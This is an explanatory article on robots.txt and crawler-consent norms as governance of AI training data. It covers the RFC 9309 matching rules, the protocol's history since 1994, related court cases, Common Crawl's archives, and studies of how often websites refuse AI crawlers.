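# Consent norms for web crawling and their limits as governance of AI training data

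## How robots.txt works and how a web page becomes training data

A robots.txt file is a plain text file that lists the parts of a website that automated programs should not visit. The site's operator places it at the top level of the site, at an address such as example.com/robots.txt. The convention dates from 1994, when most of the programs that worried operators indexed pages for search. Similar programs now gather text for training AI models, and robots.txt has become the main way for a website to refuse. How much a refusal achieves depends on who wrote it and at what stage of building a model it takes effect. It is harder to say whether a refusal can also help outsiders learn what a model was trained on, check the developer's account and hold someone accountable.

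A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically and in bulk, usually by following links from one page to the next. Whoever runs it gives it a name. GPTBot is OpenAI's crawler for training data, ClaudeBot is Anthropic's, Googlebot serves Google's search engine, and CCBot belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived web pages since 2008. The crawler sends its name with every request in a line of text called the User-Agent header, and a site operator can set rules for that crawler by writing the same name in robots.txt.

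Robots.txt depends on crawlers identifying themselves honestly. Gary Illyes, who spent years on Google's crawler team, said he could set up a fake Googlebot in "probably 30 seconds" (Rijo, 2026, *Faking Googlebot takes 30 seconds, Google's Gary Illyes says*). A site can check a crawler's identity more reliably by comparing the request's IP address with the ranges that Google, Apple, Bing and OpenAI publish.

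### Which rule a crawler obeys

The current rules date from 2022, when the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, published them as RFC 9309. Martijn Koster, who proposed the original file, wrote the standard with three Google employees. Suppose a magazine at example.com publishes this:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Crawl-delay: 10

User-agent: GPTBot
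User-agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
Disallow: /press/embargoed/

User-agent: Googlebot
Disallow: /search/
Content-Signal: ai-train=no
```

The file has three groups. Each starts with one or more User-agent lines naming crawlers, followed by the rules for those crawlers. Each rule consists of Allow or Disallow and a path, which is the part of a web address after the domain name. The asterisk at the top is a wildcard that stands for every crawler without a group of its own.

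Suppose GPTBot is about to fetch an essay at /essays/rain.html. It first downloads robots.txt and looks for the group that lists its name, ignoring capitalization. That is the middle group, so the other two don't apply. It then compares the essay's path with each rule in the group, character by character from the left. `Disallow: /` matches because every path starts with a slash. No other rule in the group matches, so GPTBot is not allowed to fetch the essay.

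A press release at /press/launch.html matches two rules, `Disallow: /` and `Allow: /press/`. *RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, specifies that the rule with the longest matching path applies. The Allow path has seven characters and the Disallow path has one, so GPTBot may fetch the press release. It may not fetch anything under /press/embargoed/, because the Disallow rule for that path is longer still, at seventeen characters. The order of the lines makes no difference. If an Allow and a Disallow rule are equivalent, the crawler should follow the Allow.

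CCBot has no group, so it falls back on the wildcard, which blocks only /drafts/. It may collect the essay that the magazine has refused to OpenAI and Anthropic. The operator needed one more User-agent line and either forgot it or had never heard of CCBot. Such mistakes are common. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited 14,000 web domains and found that 4.5% of websites had refused "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic does not recognise as its own, but not ClaudeBot.

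Even a company that runs its own crawlers has to work to keep up with crawler names. Google's own robots.txt listed 41 AI crawlers to keep them out of Google Maps, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Google blocks 41 AI crawlers from Maps in its own robots.txt*. This work makes a policy token appealing, because it is a single name that stands for a purpose such as AI training. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have pledged to support such a token, according to Moon (2026) in *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls*.

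Google states in its documentation that its crawlers never combine a named group with the wildcard group, so in this example Googlebot may fetch /drafts/, which the magazine presumably didn't intend. Many people wrongly assume that named groups add exceptions to the wildcard group's rules. In July 2026, a store owner whose file had the same problem asked why Google kept indexing spam pages that the file disallowed. Google's John Mueller explained that Google uses only the Googlebot section if there is one (Fernandez, 2026, *Mueller*). Some of Google's advertising crawlers ignore the wildcard group altogether, so an operator has to name them to refuse them (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining robots.txt*).

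Two lines in the magazine's file are not part of the standard. `Crawl-delay: 10` means that crawlers should wait ten seconds between requests. The standard lets a crawler follow or ignore extra lines, provided these don't affect how it reads the rest. CCBot obeys Crawl-delay, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and Google ignores it. `Content-Signal: ai-train=no` comes from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites. It expresses a usage preference, meaning what others may do with a page after fetching it. The magazine put this objection to training in the only group that Googlebot reads, but Google does not act on it either, as Search Engine Roundtable reported in 2026.

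Skipping a line can change which crawlers a rule applies to. If an operator writes `User-agent: Googlebot`, `Crawl-delay: 10`, `User-agent: GPTBot` and `Disallow: /` on successive lines, Google's parser ignores the second line, groups the two crawler names together and applies the `Disallow` rule to both. An operator who only wanted Google to slow down has then blocked it from the whole site.

A crawler may fetch any page that no robots.txt rule matches. An empty Disallow line has the same effect as having no robots.txt, according to Google's *Useful robots.txt rules*. The protocol is therefore opt-out, meaning that crawling is allowed unless someone explicitly refuses it.

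If the server reports that robots.txt is missing, the crawler may fetch anything on the site. If the server is failing, the crawler must treat the entire site as off limits, though after a long outage (30 days is the standard's example) it may act as if the file did not exist. In December 2026, Google corrected its public description of these cases to match the standard and its crawlers' behavior, which did not change (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Corrects How Googlebot Interprets robots.txt Specifications*).

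A crawler may also keep a copy of robots.txt instead of downloading it before every page. Under the standard, it should not use that copy for more than 24 hours unless the file is unreachable. Even a compliant crawler may therefore miss a site operator's new refusal for up to a day.

The standard often uses the word "must" to describe what a compliant crawler does, but it doesn't compel anyone to run one. Koster and colleagues write that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". If GPTBot ignored the file and requested the essay, an ordinary web server would send it, just as it would to a reader's browser. Operators who want to keep a page private need a password or something like it. They should also be wary of listing the page in robots.txt, because anyone can read the file and learn where the page is.

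### From fetch to finished model

Suppose CCBot fetches the essay in August 2026. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the crawl captured 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts between 7 and 20 August. The essay becomes one record in one of 100,000 archive files, which anyone can download in bulk from Amazon's servers.

AI developers download Common Crawl's archives. In November 2025, PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that an investigation by Alex Reisner of The Atlantic had named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon among the companies that could train on news articles from the archives. The magazine's refusal stopped GPTBot, but OpenAI can still get the essay from Common Crawl.

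Software then filters the pages by stripping away menus and adverts, discarding pages that look like junk and removing some personal information. It then removes duplicates, since the web is full of copies and repeated text wastes training time. If an aggregator had republished the essay, the surviving copy might well be the aggregator's, which has a different address and is covered by a different site's robots.txt.

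Three widely used open datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, were built this way from Common Crawl's archives. C4 draws on a crawl from April 2019, RefinedWeb on crawls from 2008 to February 2023, and Dolma on crawls from May 2020 to June 2023. The number of web domains they cover ranges from about 16 million in C4 to 45 million in Dolma.

In the training run, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch, the software slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The essay contributes a tiny share of those adjustments and isn't stored in the model as a file that someone could delete, though models can memorise passages, especially ones that appear often in the training data. The developer then usually trains the model further to follow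 instructions before releasing it.

A robots.txt refusal applies to the fetch, the first step in this sequence. Suppose the magazine notices its mistake in September and adds CCBot to the file. CCBot stops coming, but the August copy stays in the archive. Common Crawl says it honours robots.txt and responds to removal requests, but cannot edit archive files after publication. It leaves the affected pages out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. According to PPC Land, Common Crawl's storage logs show no change to any content file since 2016. Anyone who downloaded the August archive would still have the essay even if Common Crawl deleted its copy.

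Before training, a developer could check every domain in its dataset against the latest robots.txt files and drop those that now disallow crawling. RFC 9309 neither requires nor recommends this. In an October 2026 video for site owners, Google also distinguished between blocking a crawler and telling a company not to train on pages it already holds, according to the summary by Schwartz (2026), *Google Explains robots.txt Rules For AI Crawlers, Emojis, International URLs & More*.

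Google-Extended is a partial exception. It goes on the User-agent line like a crawler's name, but no crawler uses that name. If a site disallows it, Googlebot still fetches the page for search, and Google promises not to use the page to train its Gemini models. This kind of refusal applies to how the page is used after it is fetched, so its success depends entirely on how Google handles the page internally. Futurism's *Permission Planted* describes testimony that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, had excluded 80 billion tokens of opted-out text from its training while other parts of Google continued to train AI on them.

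The developer may also retrieve pages from the site after the model is trained. When someone asks an AI assistant a question, the assistant may then retrieve web pages and use them in its reply, a practice known as grounding. The program that retrieves the pages is called a user-triggered fetcher. OpenAI's is named ChatGPT-User, and the magazine's file names only GPTBot, so the file does not block ChatGPT-User from fetching the essay. Google treats the protocol as not applying to fetchers that its users control.

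### Request, permission and reservation

People often use the word "consent" for three different acts. One is the request made by a line in robots.txt. A magazine can use such a line to ask OpenAI not to crawl an essay, but the protocol attaches no consequence to whether OpenAI complies.

Permission comes from whoever is entitled to give it, which for the essay might be the freelancer who wrote it or, if the freelancer sold the rights, the magazine. It can carry conditions, such as a fee, a time limit, or a credit.

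European copyright law has a general exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text and data, but a rightholder can exclude a work from it by saying so in the right form. This reservation changes what the law allows, whether or not the developer agrees to it. A robots.txt line may be a valid reservation, but the file's syntax doesn't settle that question, which is for lawyers and courts to decide.

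A request made through robots.txt is easily confused with a reservation of rights. In a statement at the World Intellectual Property Organization, for example, Google described robots.txt as "technical rights reservations made by web page owners". That description also equates owning a web page with owning the rights in what appears there.

The person who writes a page often doesn't write the site's robots.txt file. A freelancer has no say in a magazine's file, which is written by the magazine's web team or supplied by a software package or network provider. Cloudflare counted more than 3.8 million domains using its managed robots.txt in September 2025. On forums and social networks, thousands of authors share one file that none of them can edit. Longpre and colleagues estimate that sites made up mainly of user contributions supply 28% of the tokens in C4, 37% in Dolma and 40% in RefinedWeb.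 The margins of error are wide (plus or minus 33 points for RefinedWeb), but even the low estimates leave a lot of text whose authors did not write the rules. When Google launched Google-Extended, its *An update on web publisher controls* offered the choice to "a website administrator".

A site's operator can refuse crawlers even if the writer would have been happy to see the essay in a training set, or allow them even if the writer objects. A missing restriction is even harder to interpret, because the operator may welcome AI training or may not have touched the file since 2009. The audit does not treat a missing restriction as consent. That seems right, since the protocol makes a page available to crawlers by default, whether or not anybody asked the author.

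### Provenance, auditability and accountability

Even if every crawler obeyed every robots.txt file, the public would not know what was in any particular model's training data. That requires provenance, a record of where each part of a training set came from, when, and on what terms. Common Crawl's index provides some of this record. According to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets that also hosts the archive, the index has one row for each captured page, giving the host, the result of the fetch and a pointer to the stored copy. Someone could use it to find the magazine's essay among two billion other pages. The terms are harder to recover, but a researcher could match the pages to the robots.txt files Common Crawl collected, which it stores as a separate set.

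Auditability means that someone outside the developer can check a claim about the training data. Longpre and colleagues were able to do this for the three open datasets because the datasets were public. They took the domains the datasets draw on, collected monthly copies of those sites' robots.txt files from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and traced how the restrictions changed between January 2016 and April 2024. If a developer publishes neither its training set nor a list of sources, outside researchers can still collect old robots.txt files, but they can't compare them with the data the developer used.

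Accountability requires someone who must answer for a breach and someone who can impose a consequence. Press Gazette reported that in 2026 a lawyer for Digital Content Next, a trade body for large American publishers, sent Common Crawl a letter demanding that it stop collecting protected articles from the trade body's members and remove those already in the archive. The letter identifies an organisation to answer the complaint, but a trade body can't fine Common Crawl or order it to delete anything, so the publishers would need a court to do that.

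## 1994 to 2022: why search engines obeyed a voluntary rule

Robots.txt carried no penalties in 1994 either. Its creators wanted to stop crawlers, which they called robots, from overwhelming small web servers. Martijn Koster, who worked at the British software company Nexor, ran one of those servers. In *Robots in the Web* (1995), he described a robot that had visited his site the week he was writing and requested page after page without a pause. The server had run fine for weeks but crashed after 170 requests.

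Robots caused problems besides speed. Some sites had a script that answered every request with a page linking one level further down, so a robot that followed the links would never finish. Koster called such places "black holes". Other links triggered an action, such as casting a vote, whenever a robot followed them.

Koster first tried etiquette, using *Guidelines for Robot Writers* (1993) to ask programmers to give each robot a name and a contact address, fetch pages slowly, and stay near the computer while the robot ran so that people could complain. He also told them to "do something back" by publishing what they collected, since they were using other people's machines. Not everyone was so considerate, and Koster wrote that he had been ready to strangle someone who had bypassed the barriers on his server to show that limiting access on the web was difficult.

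On 25 February 1994 Koster proposed an exclusion file in *Important* (1994), a message to a mailing list for web developers. He asked readers not to reopen the debate over whether robots were good or bad. The proposal had the advantage of needing no changes to servers, browsers or the web's protocols. Koster had compiled a list of all known robots and reported that the major robot writers favoured the idea.

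Members of a separate mailing list for robots reached a consensus on 30 June. Three days later, in *ANNOUNCE* (1994), Koster wrote that most robots already used the file or soon would. The agreed text, *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) on Koster's Web Robots Pages, includes the disclaimer "It is not enforced by anybody" and concedes that only a server's administrator could maintain the file.

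The file only partly solved the problem of overloaded servers. An administrator could use it to keep a robot out of the parts of a site that strained the server most, or off the site altogether, but couldn't use it to ask a robot to wait between requests. Still, Koster reported fewer incidents by 1995. It helped that most of the people who had agreed to the rule were the ones it restrained.

### What a crawler's operator had to lose

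In 1994 there were few enough crawler operators for Koster to list them, and they read the same mailing lists. That October, Nick Arnett, who was preparing a full-text index for a web conference, warned site owners that his spider would hit their servers "fairly hard". Roy Fielding, at the University of California, Irvine, called this "just plain irresponsible". In *No Nasty Robots!* (1994), Daniel Connolly wrote that his own company's spider had visited no site more than once a minute, and that a colleague had taken only a few hours to program this. He pointed Arnett to Koster's guidelines and warned him that people online would not be pleased if he ignored them. In 1995 Koster wrote that there was "considerable public pressure" to comply with robots.txt.

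After search became a business, large companies kept complying for a commercial reason rather than for fear of being scolded on a mailing list. Sites gave search engines their pages and received visitors in return. A guide from the technical publisher O'Reilly noted that many administrators welcomed robots as a way to attract potential customers.

Search engines and site operators also dealt with each other repeatedly. A search engine has to keep returning to a site for new pages, so an operator who caught its crawler in a forbidden directory could identify the crawler by name and block it from the whole site on later visits. A search engine that ignored the rule therefore risked losing access to the whole site and stood to gain only what the forbidden pages would add to its index.

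Site operators mostly used robots.txt to exclude temporary files, duplicate pages and scripts that generated endless pages, which would often have added nothing to a search index. In *The robots.txt standard* (2022), Sebastian Nagel, an engineer at Common Crawl, gave the example of the German newspaper Die Zeit. Its default rules excluded templates, duplicated pages and user comments, and Nagel noted that such rules improve search results. The long record of compliance is weaker evidence for the norm than it looks, because search engines seldom lost much by obeying.

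If this explanation is right, the voluntary rule should work less well once a crawler stops sending visitors. Site operators have less reason to admit such a crawler, so they should refuse more often and close whole sites instead of a few useless directories. A crawler's operator who obeys then loses pages it wants. The threat of exclusion is also weaker, because a company that has already copied a site for training loses only the pages added later. Reputation and the law may still restrain a large company that has published its crawler's name, but they do much less to restrain someone who crawls under a false name.

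Recent evidence on site operators' choices fits the first part of this prediction. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) examined the robots.txt files of 569 startups. Fifteen blocked at least one AI training crawler while admitting the crawlers that feed AI search, which can send visitors to their sites. None blocked an AI search crawler while admitting every training crawler. The numbers are small, and 82% of the sites named no AI crawler, but startups want people to find them and so have less reason than newspapers to block crawlers.

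Evidence on crawlers' behaviour complicates this explanation. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) studied traffic to 36 websites run by the researchers' university in the United States and found search engine crawlers among the least compliant groups. The group included many crawlers besides Google's. The most active was YisouSpider, which serves a Chinese search engine and presumably sends few visitors to an American university. The exchange of access for visitors may never have been strong enough to restrain such crawlers, though the experiment did not test that.

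### Counting the refusals

In *A Large-Scale Study of Robots.txt* (2007), Sun, Zhuang and Giles gave the first broad picture of how sites used the file. They visited 7,593 university, government, newspaper and company websites five times between December 2005 and October 2006. The share with a robots.txt file rose from 35% to 38.5% in that time. The file was much more common on American university sites (46%) than on Asian ones (15%).

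Most operators didn't single out particular crawlers. Nearly 94% of the files had rules for the wildcard, and of the 1,056 crawler names in them, almost three quarters appeared only once or twice. Many operators also made mistakes. The researchers found 282 files with ambiguous rules and 23 that used a generic name such as "robot", which matched no particular crawler. They concluded that the web needed an official standard.

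The same group then asked whether operators favoured some search engines over others. According to Nagel, they counted the forbidden paths in 3,000 files and found that crawlers from search engines with a larger market share received better treatment. They worried that this could entrench the leading search engines, since a new one can't compete if it can't read the same pages.

A team at Yahoo disagreed. Kolay, D'Alberto and colleagues, in *A Larger Scale Study of Robots.txt*, surveyed about 6 million sites in 2008 to correct what they saw as the earlier survey's shortcomings, and found no significant preference for any search engine. (Nagel cites their paper as support for the bias, although its abstract reports the opposite.)

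The researchers may disagree partly because they counted different sites. Many operators of ordinary sites have never edited their robots.txt file. The software company Intoli downloaded the files of the million most popular sites for *Analyzing One Million robots.txt Files* and found that the most common patterns largely reflected shared origins, such as the default file that comes with the publishing software WordPress. A preference held by a minority of operators could easily go unnoticed in a sample like that.

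Nagel looked only at the top 10,000 domains, where someone is more likely to have thought about the rules for crawlers. In Common Crawl's August 2022 crawl, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, 7,588 of these domains had a robots.txt file.

| Crawler | Main use | Sites closing everything to it |
|---|---|---|
| Googlebot | Web search | 38 |
| Bingbot | Web search | 55 |
| CCBot | Common Crawl's archive | 117 |
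| Baiduspider | Chinese web search | 156 |
| ia_archiver | Web archiving | 177 |
| AhrefsBot | Data for search marketers | 318 |

Google and Microsoft's Bing are close together, roughly as the Yahoo team reported. The larger gap is between them and the crawlers that bring a typical site few visitors or none. Also in 2022, 78 sites closed everything to any crawler they had no specific rules for, but only 38 closed everything to Googlebot, so at least 40 had made an exception for it.

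Nagel's counts cover only complete exclusions and don't show why operators chose them. An operator might block AhrefsBot because it helps competitors or because it makes too many requests. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if operators let crawlers copy their pages in return for visitors, and it existed before most operators had heard of AI training.

Some site operators reversed the opt-out convention. LinkedIn's robots.txt file closed the site to all crawlers by default and gave an email address for requesting permission. Apple took advantage of the access that sites gave Google. Since 2015, its crawler, Applebot, has followed the rules for Googlebot on any site that has no rules for Applebot. By Nagel's count, that policy cut the number of leading sites closed to Applebot from 75 to 43.

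These surveys recorded operators' rules but did not test whether crawlers followed them. Sun, Councill and Giles tested compliance in *The Ethicality of Web Crawlers* by setting up websites with different robots.txt rules and recording what visiting crawlers did. Most commercial crawlers had low violation scores, but many of them consistently broke or misread certain rules. The common belief that search engines obeyed robots.txt is therefore only roughly right.

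### The Internet Archive changes its mind

The Internet Archive's compliance is harder to explain as an exchange. This American non-profit runs the Wayback Machine, which keeps old copies of web pages and sends few visitors to the live ones. Yet for years it did more than the robots.txt protocol required. If a site's current file excluded the Archive's crawler, the Archive also hid the copies it had made of that site in the past. Because it had little traffic to offer site owners, it had good reason to avoid disputes with them.

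In April 2017 Mark Graham, the director of the Wayback Machine, wrote that the Internet Archive was looking to stop consulting robots.txt more broadly. It had stopped doing so on US government and military sites a few months earlier. It would still respond to removal requests sent by email.

Graham argued that site operators wrote their robots.txt files with search engines in mind. They excluded duplicate pages and large files, for instance, which an archive needs for a complete copy. He also said that when a company closed and its domain lapsed, the domain often ended up with a robots.txt file that excluded every crawler, and the old site's entire history vanished from the Wayback Machine. Archive Team, a separate group of volunteers who copy websites that are about to close, had already called robots.txt "a suicide note" and rejected the protocol outright.

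The point about abandoned domains is good, but it supports a smaller change than Graham's. The Archive could have applied each robots.txt file only to pages it captured while that file was in force. A new owner would then have had no control over captures of the old site, and the original owner's refusal would still have counted.

Other crawler operators can also use Graham's argument about search engines. An AI developer could say that a site owner who wrote a wildcard rule in 2010 was thinking of search engines, not language models. The Archive has a stronger claim than most to an exception, because it preserves a public record and takes removal requests. But once each crawler operator decides whether a rule was meant for it, the rule gives the site little control over who crawls it. Some news publishers have since blocked the Archive itself, partly because they worry that AI companies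 could collect their articles from its copies.

### Two early court cases

American courts gave the convention some indirect legal weight, first in a dispute over online auctions. Bidder's Edge ran a website that let people compare auctions across several sites, and it sent crawlers to eBay about 100,000 times a day. After the companies failed to agree on a licence, eBay told Bidder's Edge to stop and blocked its IP addresses, but Bidder's Edge kept crawling from others.

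In May 2000 a federal judge in California, Ronald Whyte, ordered Bidder's Edge to stop crawling eBay without written permission while the case continued. He held that eBay was likely to succeed with a claim of trespass to chattels, an old doctrine against interfering with someone else's movable property, in this case eBay's servers. eBay said the crawlers made up at most 1.53% of the requests it received. Whyte reasoned that if he allowed them, other companies would send crawlers too, and together they could do real harm.

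The judge relied partly on eBay's use of robots.txt, according to eWeek's *No Bots Allowed!* (2001). Jay Monahan, a lawyer for eBay, told the magazine, "We likened it to a no trespassing sign, and the court agreed." The robots.txt file was only part of eBay's evidence, since eBay had also directly demanded that Bidder's Edge stop. The companies later settled, so no higher court reviewed the order. The claim also depended on a burden on eBay's servers, so it is a poor fit for a publisher that objects to how its articles are used after a crawler has collected them without straining its servers.

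A federal court in Nevada decided *Field v. Google* in January 2006. Blake Field, a lawyer and writer, had put 51 of his works online, and he sued Google for copyright infringement because its search results included links to stored copies of them. He knew that adding a "no-archive" tag to his pages would prevent this, but he deliberately left it out. His robots.txt file allowed all crawlers.

The court ruled for Google on several separate grounds, including fair use. It also held that Field had given Google an implied licence, because he knew how Google would use his pages and how to stop it, and chose not to. This comes close to treating silence as permission, but Field was unusually well informed and, the court found, had set out to manufacture a claim. The reasoning is much weaker against a site owner who has never heard of the tag, and weaker still against a freelancer who can't edit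 the site.

### The long road to a standard

Koster tried to make robots.txt an official standard. In December 1996 he submitted a more exact version, *A Method for Web Robots Control* (1996), to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Such drafts expire after six months, and this one never became a standard. In *Evaluation of the Standard for Robots Exclusion* (1996), Koster recommended that a standards body back any future version.

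The same paper identified a problem that AI training would make much worse. Operators were using Disallow lines to make two different requests, that robots not fetch a page and that search engines not list it. Koster suggested putting indexing instructions in the page itself, where the author could control them. Search engines adopted such tags, including the one that Field left out, and robots.txt remained a file about fetching.

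By 2001 Koster had lost his enthusiasm for a formal standard, and he told eWeek that he didn't intend to take the protocol to a standards body. An informal convention might carry less weight in court, but he thought this might not be bad for people who wanted the web to remain open. He disliked sites using robots.txt merely to keep robots away from pages that anyone could read, and he thought some robots had legitimate reasons to ignore it, such as searching for copyright infringement.

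Nobody else had a pressing reason to take over. The informal version worked well enough for search engines, which could add features without asking anyone. Publishers wanted more, and in 2006 a group of their trade bodies proposed the Automated Content Access Protocol, which would have let them attach detailed permissions to their pages. The major search engines did not adopt it. The companies that ran the crawlers decided which lines in a site's file had any effect.

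Because the convention was informal, crawlers could read the same file differently. Under Koster's 1996 draft, a robot was to follow the first rule that matched a page, whereas Google followed the longest matching rule. A robot built to the draft would have skipped the example magazine's press releases, because `Disallow: /` comes before `Allow: /press/` in the magazine's file.

On 1 July 2019, Google announced in *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* that it had worked with Koster, website operators and other search engines on a new draft of the protocol for the IETF. About half a billion websites relied on the protocol by then, and Google argued that its ambiguities made it hard for site owners to write correct rules. The draft kept the 1994 rules and covered cases they had left undefined, such as what a crawler should do when the server fails.

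It did not add a way to say what others could do with a page after fetching it, and Google removed one that some operators had been using. Rijo recounts that a day after the announcement, the company said it would stop honouring unofficial lines in robots.txt, including "noindex", which operators used to ask Google to leave a page out of search results. They could still put that instruction in the page itself.

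Google described the protocol as letting publishers decide what crawlers could fetch and what could be "potentially shown to interested users". This reflected the long-standing exchange in which publishers gave search engines access to their pages and received visitors in return. The IETF's *Robots Exclusion Protocol* made the rules a proposed standard on 9 September 2022, less than three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

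## 2022 to 2024: refusals arrive after the training sets were built

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it had not yet named a crawler for training data, so site operators could not single out OpenAI in robots.txt. They could have refused Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, but few did, and developers had already been training on Common Crawl's archives for years. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that filtered versions of the archive made up more than 80% of the training text for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and for Meta's Llama. Early versions of the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney were trained on LAION-5B, a list of billions of captioned images that its makers extracted from Common Crawl.

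OpenAI introduced GPTBot in early August 2023 and told site operators how to refuse it. The New York Times, Reuters and CNN soon refused. According to Axios' *Major websites are blocking AI crawlers from accessing their content* (2023), the share of the 1,000 most visited websites that refused GPTBot rose from 9.1% to 12% in one week that month. OpenAI said the pages GPTBot crawled might improve "future models", and a refusal did not affect the models OpenAI had already trained.

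### Crawler names that fetch nothing

Google added Google-Extended in September 2023, and Apple added Applebot-Extended in June 2024. Both are robots.txt labels for a use of crawled pages, and neither fetches pages itself. If the example magazine disallows Applebot-Extended, Applebot can still copy an essay for Apple's search features, but Apple promises not to train its generative models on that essay.

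Because Google-Extended makes no requests of its own, a site's operator can't block it with a firewall or check the server log to see whether Google is keeping its promise. An operator who refuses GPTBot can at least check the log to see whether it came back. An operator who doesn't trust Google's promise has to refuse Googlebot itself and disappear from Google's search results.

The list of crawler names a publisher might refuse soon grew long. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, tracks 63 in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, including five for Anthropic. About 34% of the news publishers it checked refuse the mistaken name "anthropic-ai", nearly as many as refuse ClaudeBot.

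### An audit of 14,000 domains

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., July 2024) is the most detailed record of how sites responded to the new names. The researchers took the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text to each of C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, which came to about 3,950 domains because the lists overlapped. They added 10,000 domains picked at random from the 10.1 million that appear in all three datasets.

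The study used monthly copies of each site's robots.txt to record how much the site restricted crawlers from seven organisations: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. The scale ran from having no robots.txt file, through disallowing some directories, to disallowing the whole site. The study counted all of a domain's tokens as restricted if the domain disallowed all crawling by at least one of the seven.

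The restricted share of tokens in the three datasets rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% by April 2024. Among the large domains, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, depending on the dataset, and for news sites in that group it rose from 3% to nearly 45%. Most of the newly restricted sites had previously restricted only some directories or search pages, which suggests that someone was already maintaining their robots.txt files.

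In these figures, a site counts as restricted even if it refuses only OpenAI, and OpenAI accounts for most of the total. Among C4's largest domains, sites supplying 25.9% of the tokens had refused OpenAI's crawlers entirely. The share was 13.3% for Anthropic and for Common Crawl, 9.8% for Google's robots.txt token for AI, and 4.1% for Meta. Meta could still collect most of what OpenAI could not, probably because fewer site operators had heard of its crawler.

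Restricted text also remains in the datasets, which developers can still download. The percentages measure how much a compliant crawler would lose if it collected the same sites again in 2024. Longpre and colleagues expected another 2% to 4% of all tokens to be restricted by April 2025, and they warned that developers who obeyed the restrictions would end up with older text and less news.

The researchers also had software classify each site's terms of service, the legal conditions a site sets for its visitors. Sites whose terms restricted crawling supplied about 45% of C4's tokens, compared with 5% for sites that blocked crawlers through robots.txt. The 45% estimate has a margin of error of about 15 points, but even the low end is far above 5%. Much of the restriction in these terms has little to do with AI, since terms that mention generative AI became common only in 2024. Most crawlers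 ignore terms of service, though a site may be able to enforce them in court.

A site's terms and its robots.txt file often disagreed. The audit gives a figure of 35.1% for sites whose terms forbid crawling but which have no robots.txt file, and 20.3% for sites with a restrictive file and no terms. (The larger number is hard to square with the audit's own finding that almost every large domain now has a robots.txt file. It may include files that restrict nothing.)

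Some of the disagreement arises because terms can set conditions that robots.txt can't, such as allowing academic use but forbidding commercial use, or forbidding anyone to build a competing service. An operator who objects only to commercial training may therefore close the site to everyone, including university researchers.

### How many sites refuse now

More recent counts range from 3% to 79%, mostly because they cover different kinds of site. The high end comes from nearly 100 leading British and American news sites. Tobitt (2026) reported that count in *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training*, using data from *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?*, a study by the marketing-software company BuzzStream. The low end comes from 569 startups that Mehri and colleagues checked in October 2026. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti read the robots.txt files of the million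 most visited websites in September 2025 and, separately, those of 3,668 news outlets. The IPTC's 2026 count covers about 504 news publishers, including those whose files blocked its own crawler.

| Sites | Refusing | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Million most visited | GPTBot | 10.6% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Thousand most visited | GPTBot | 25.2% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| 3,668 news outlets | GPTBot | 34.2% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
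| About 504 news publishers | GPTBot | 38.1% | IPTC |
| Nearly 100 top UK and US news sites | At least one training crawler | 79% | BuzzStream |
| 569 startups | At least one training crawler | 3.2% | Mehri and colleagues |

The 79% figure covers sites that refuse at least one training crawler. Only 14% of the sites in that study refuse every AI crawler. In the IPTC's broader sample, half the publishers refuse none of the 63 names, while about a quarter refuse 21 or more. Few single out just one or two companies, and those that do may have a contract. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that The Wall Street Journal and Le Monde, among others, admit OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals and refuse those of its rivals.

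Ninety-eight of the startups' files name OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot. Most of these startups allow it, and only 11 sites refuse it.

Refusals were already common among large news sites by the end of 2023. Richard Fletcher found in *How many news websites block AI crawlers* that 48% of the most popular news sites in ten countries refused OpenAI, ranging from 79% in the United States to 20% in Mexico and Poland. A few weeks later, Maher (2024) found in *Which of the top 100 UK and US news websites are blocking* that 45 of 106 leading sites (42%) refused no AI crawlers. BuzzStream puts that share at 18%. The lists of sites differ, so the size of the change is uncertain, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that refusals of AI crawlers rose from 2023 to 2025 while refusals of Googlebot stayed flat.

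### Which news remains

Refusal rates among news outlets varied with political slant and accuracy. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sorted outlets using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that scores them on both. Of the outlets rated neutral, 58% refused GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. Of those rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% refused, compared with 3.7% of those rated low.

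Sites with a politically balanced American audience have only recently become more likely to refuse AI crawlers than sites whose audience leans heavily to one side. In September 2022, before AI-specific crawler names existed, 2.6% of sites with balanced audiences and 3.0% of those with partisan audiences refused CCBot. By 2025, 18.5% of the first group refused GPTBot, compared with about 7% of the second.

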